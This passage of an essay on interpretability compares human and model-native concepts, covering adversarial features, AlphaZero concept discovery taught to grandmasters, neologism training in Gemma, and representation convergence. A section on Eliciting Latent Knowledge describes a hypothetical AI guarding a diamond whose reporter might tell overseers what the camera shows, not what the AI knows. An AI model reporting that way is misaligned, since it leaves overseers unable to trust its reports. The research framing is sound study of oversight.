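| People and the network | Both count the same animals as striped | Stripes raised the score, if an intervention confirms it |
| Only people | People separate wild animals from tame ones, and the network doesn't | The tests that looked for the concept and failed to find it |
| Only the network | The network relies on a texture that nobody has named | Examples of the pattern and its effect on the score, without a ready-made name |
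| Both, with partial overlap | The network's category includes slatted shadows as well as stripes | Where the two categories agree and where they differ |

When a human concept partly overlaps a network's category, it is easy to mistake the two for a match. Suppose people call 40 of 100 photographs striped, the network's category covers 50, and 36 are in both. "Striped" is a decent label for the category, but it is the wrong explanation for the 14 photographs in the category that people don't call striped.

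Testing human-defined concepts can't reveal a category that only the network has, because each test covers only a concept that researchers have already listed. If the network detects an unnamed texture that occurs mostly on fur, "furry" may be the best match on the list even though it is wrong. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues could show that the list leaves out something the network uses, but not what. To find out, researchers have to start from the network, for example by browsing features found by dictionary learning or by comparing cases where the network makes different choices.

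### Patterns people don't notice

Some early evidence for model-native categories came from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them, such as a panda labelled a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these alterations change patterns that predict the class in ordinary pictures. Suppose *y* is 1 for pictures of the class and −1 for others, and *f(x)* is the value of a pattern *f* in picture *x*. The pattern is useful if *y · f(x)* is positive on average. A useful pattern is fragile if the worst tiny change to each picture makes that average negative.

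Researchers tested this on small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training.

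The alterations might also have slightly strengthened visible features. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animal would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still about 44%. The new network must have learned something from the alterations that is also present in ordinary pictures.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran later built some that fool a classifier, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. The experiment shows that networks can use regularities people don't see, but it tests those regularities together, so it doesn't isolate any one of them or show that one has a stable extension.

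### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for individual model-native concepts because people have written down so much of what they know about the game. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a search through possible continuations with a network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning.

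Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant. In practice, they look for a direction in AlphaZero's activation space that helps explain why it selects one plan over another.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61%. Ideas that separate the two are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some inferior lines that it also considered. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after move *t* of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation at the same point in an inferior one, they look for the vector *v* that minimises

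|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v · z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v · z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

Minimising the sum of the absolute values favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, the formula allows *v* = 0, so a working version has to require a minimum difference. Suppose the minimum is 1, the layer has two units, and the preferred line exceeds the inferior one by (2, 1) after the first move and (2, −1) after the second. The best vector is (0.5, 0), which ignores the second unit because giving it any weight would increase the difference after one move and reduce it after the other.

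Most of the resulting vectors were of no use, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter was teachability. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions in which its vector favoured AlphaZero's plan. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the reported results, students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when tested on random positions. Brief training on one concept could bring a student to a level that AlphaZero's ordinary training took 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

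The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and worked out the main directions in which each set of activations varies. A vector's novelty is

(error when rebuilding *v* from *k* human-game directions) − (error when rebuilding *v* from *k* AlphaZero-game directions),

where each error is a squared distance. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the first human-game direction is (1, 0) and the first AlphaZero-game direction is (0, 1), the errors are 0.64 and 0.36 and the novelty is 0.28. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 survived.

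The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the score depends on which patterns occur in human games. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid playing it because it is too risky. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because any verbal description will make a new concept sound like an old one.

They also counted the independent directions in each set of activations. At one late layer, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, even though the input positions from human games were slightly more varied. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is suggestive, but an independent direction need not be a concept, and at another late layer both counts were 64.

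### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

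| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts are the sample, eight gains, three zeros and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The average is still more than two standard errors above zero in that case, but the evidence is much less decisive than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

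The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less likely to be affected. They could have checked by giving some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, just as they compared the student network with students trained on such positions. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the players learned 13 particular concepts or got a general feel for how AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

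One of the puzzles gives some idea of what was new. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square to provoke a pawn move, and in one continuation then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still come out ahead. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but strong players don't expect them together in a position like this. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle went from none of four puzzles correct to two of four.

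Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what unites the puzzles for this concept. They describe it roughly as improving the placement of one's pieces by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and a graph of its relations to known concepts linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They speculate that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of each piece and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. So the main novelty of these concepts may be when they apply. Someone who distinguishes concepts by their parts might therefore see this one as a new use for old concepts, while someone who distinguishes them by the positions they cover would call it new, since no existing chess term picks out the same positions.

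### New words for new concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to name what they learned. Hewitt and colleagues think that names will be necessary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine is therefore a problem of communication, in which each side needs a way to refer to the other's concepts.
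3. Existing words bring human meanings with them. Researchers who call a unit a "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.
4. Words that survive in a language are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and they combine with other words. A complete list of a network's weights is too detailed to work like this, and a list of its outputs tells us too little.
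5. So people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want machines to learn.

They assume the first step without trying to prove it, though they offer the AlphaZero study as support. The third step seems right, given the coffee feature that responded to coffins.

One demonstration adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data are prompts containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

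Researchers taught Gemma, a family of Google's language models, a new word to replace "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On new requests, the model never met the length requirement without the new word, but met it much more often with it.

A second word stood for diversity. Hewitt and colleagues tested it by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a particular number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance was only about 20%, close to the 2/9 expected if it only ever guessed those two numbers. Adding the word made its guesses much more varied.

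Length and diversity are concepts that people already have, so these experiments show only that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. A third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scored and lowest-scored ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, though the training had never used the word with "not". On average, Gemma scored the "extremely" responses 3.8 and the "extremely not" responses 3.2.

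The response to "not" is the best evidence that the new word works like a word and isn't just a switch. But the experiment also supports the view that existing words are enough, because Hewitt and colleagues explain what Gemma's "good" means in ordinary English: rich language counts toward it and refusals count against it. They consider the objection that people can describe a new thing by combining old terms. They accept that a long description may always be possible, but reply that it would be unwieldy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one from scratch every time, and there could be no "houseboat". This is a good argument for shorthand, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim suggested by the paper's title, that existing language is unable to express machine concepts.

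In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), members of the same group asked models to explain their new words. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem to people unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in much the same way. These synonyms are better evidence for the first premise than the original experiments, because an English speaker who relied on their usual meaning would be misled.

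### Mismatch as a translation problem

With either an old or a new vocabulary, someone has to judge whether the translation between a network's terms and a person's is correct. According to Barbiero and colleagues, a sound translation must preserve which objects satisfy each sentence, so that the translation, as the person understands it, picks out the same objects as the original. It should also preserve reasoning, so that translating a description and then drawing a conclusion gives the same result as drawing the conclusion first and then translating it.

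Suppose a person has only the terms "red", "round" and "fruit" to describe the cherry, tomato, fire engine and blue ball from the earlier example. If a network has a category that covers just the cherry and the tomato, both "fruit" and "red and round" are sound translations of it. Adding a banana makes the two translations differ, because a banana is a fruit but isn't red and round. Soundness therefore depends on which objects are included.

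If the network's category instead covers just the cherry and the fire engine, no combination of the three terms picks out exactly those two. The closest is "red", which also includes the tomato. The category is then a concept that only the network has, although this depends on the vocabulary, since a person who could add "shiny" might be able to describe it exactly.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, focus on whether a person could work out which name belongs to which part of a network. They imagine someone with a set of knobs, each of which changes one human concept in the input, and a display of the network's variables. The names can be transferred if two conditions hold:

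- Each of the network's variables responds to only one knob. If that knob stays fixed, turning the others makes no difference to the variable.
- As the person turns the knob up, the variable on average either always rises or always falls.

Suppose a network has two variables, *M*₁ = redness + roundness and *M*₂ = redness − roundness.

| Object | Redness | Roundness | *M*₁ | *M*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
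| Cherry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*M*₁ is the same for the fire engine and the blue ball, and changing either redness or roundness changes both variables, so neither variable can be called "redness" or "roundness". No information is lost, however, because (*M*₁ + *M*₂)/2 equals redness exactly, and a linear probe would detect it perfectly. A probe can therefore find a human concept in a network whose individual variables fail Marconato and colleagues' test.

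The second condition rules out variables that depend on a single concept in a confusing way. If a variable were 0.2 for no redness, 0.9 for some and 0.4 for a lot, it would respond only to redness, but a person watching it would struggle to learn what it meant. The condition does allow separate variables for a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

Marconato and colleagues also allow groups of variables to match groups of concepts. A network might encode an object's position as a distance and an angle, where a person thinks of left–right and up–down. Each of the network's variables mixes two human ones, but people can follow the conversion. Marconato and colleagues wouldn't allow a group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, because the two are unrelated. Which mixtures people can follow is a psychological question, and the answer varies from person to person. For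 example, "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

Their conditions test a network's variables against concepts that a person already has, so a purely model-native concept necessarily fails them. Teaching the person a new concept, as Schut and colleagues tried to do, adds a concept that the variables can be tested against.

### Answers nobody can check

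Translation becomes much harder when a model contains information that people can't verify. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate this problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's model of the vault may then contain the fact that the diamond is gone, while the camera shows nothing wrong.

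One possible remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's activations. The training examples have to be ones where people know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on them: one that translates what the AI's model contains into human terms, and one that works out what a person would conclude from the camera. The two disagree only when the camera is misleading, and people would not need the reporter if they could recognise those cases.

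Ontology identification is the part of this problem that concerns categories. The AI's model might have no variable for the diamond, only a huge number of finer-grained variables, and someone would have to say which arrangements of them count as "the diamond is there". A translation that fits the available examples may still be wrong on others, just as flexible maps could match the adding network to more than one algorithm.

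### Whether capable networks converge

The distinction between human-defined and model-native concepts would matter less if capable AI systems ended up with the categories people already use. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, they mostly will. The hypothesis has three parts. The first is that only a small summary of a physical system matters far away from it. A gas, for example, affects its surroundings mainly through its temperature, pressure and volume rather than the paths of individual molecules. The second is that many different kinds of learner will find the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are largely the concepts people use.

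In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related claim that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To measure this, they gave pictures to one network and the matching captions to another, then calculated the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two networks had in common. Better language models agreed more closely with image networks, as the hypothesis predicts, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. With roughly a thousand items, chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret this partial agreement.

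*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) offers stronger support. Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's encodings of text into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. The translated encodings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, which would hardly be possible unless the models arranged texts in much the same way. However, all of the models had learned from text that people wrote, so they might have the same categories because they picked them up from human writing.

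A 2026 reassessment by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity measures tend to rise with network size, even where there is no real relationship. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but different networks still tended to give items the same neighbours. This supports a weaker claim than the original one, and shared neighbours don't determine where one category ends and the next begins.

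None of these measurements compares networks with people directly. AlphaZero is a useful case because it wasn't trained on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its activations, and that many of these concepts became readable around when its knowledge of openings developed fastest. This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful enough for a very different system to learn the same information, though probes can't show that AlphaZero uses them.

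In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Accuracy could also fall without any alien concepts, if later layers discard information that the network no longer needs to choose a move, or encode it in a form the probes couldn't detect.

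Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines outgrow human abilities. This is plausible, since a system that does what people can't may well rely on distinctions people don't make. The two sets of concepts could still overlap considerably, as AlphaZero seems to have both familiar and unfamiliar chess concepts. To explain a particular decision, it matters more whether the decision depends on unfamiliar concepts than how many concepts the network shares with people.

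### Understandable, learnable or neither

Researchers who agree about all this evidence can still disagree about whether a pattern that only a network uses is a concept.

The argument for requiring concepts to be meaningful to people, as Ghorbani and colleagues do for explanations, is practical. Explanations are for people, and a doctor who is told that "pattern 4,071" caused a diagnosis still does not know why it was made. But if people had to understand something for it to count as a concept, a network would gain a concept whenever somebody worked out what it was doing, even though the network had not changed.

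Schut and colleagues require only that another agent can learn a concept and then use it on a new task. This definition includes ideas that nobody can yet put into words. For example, the grandmaster solved two new puzzles for a concept that the researchers could describe only roughly. The texture that the dermatologist has no name for is a human concept of the same kind.

If a concept has to be learnable, it is hard to decide who must be able to learn it. A student network had learned all 13 chess concepts well enough to pass the test, but the grandmasters improved on only eight. The puzzles for the other five may have been harder, or four examples may have been too few. It would be strange to conclude that those five were concepts for the student network but not for people, or that they would become concepts if the players had another week. A new network can also easily learn the fragile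 patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, though people apparently can't learn them by looking.

Zhang and colleagues identify a concept with the set of inputs that activate a neuron, and don't require that people can understand or learn it. An advantage of this view is that what counts as a concept doesn't depend on the observer. But it also admits every accidental set, including ones that make no difference to the output. A stricter view could add Freiesleben's requirement that the part of the network has a function, which also doesn't depend on people. Boge would still disagree, since he thinks that networks have only functional proxies for concepts.

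We can narrow the disagreement by asking separately whether a network uses a category and whether anyone can understand it. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats these as different stages. The first verifies that a concept influences the model, and the second translates it into a form people can interpret. A researcher could complete the first stage for the unnamed texture in the animal classifier and fail at the second. She could show that the network relies on something, where it occurs and how much it matters, without knowing what it is.
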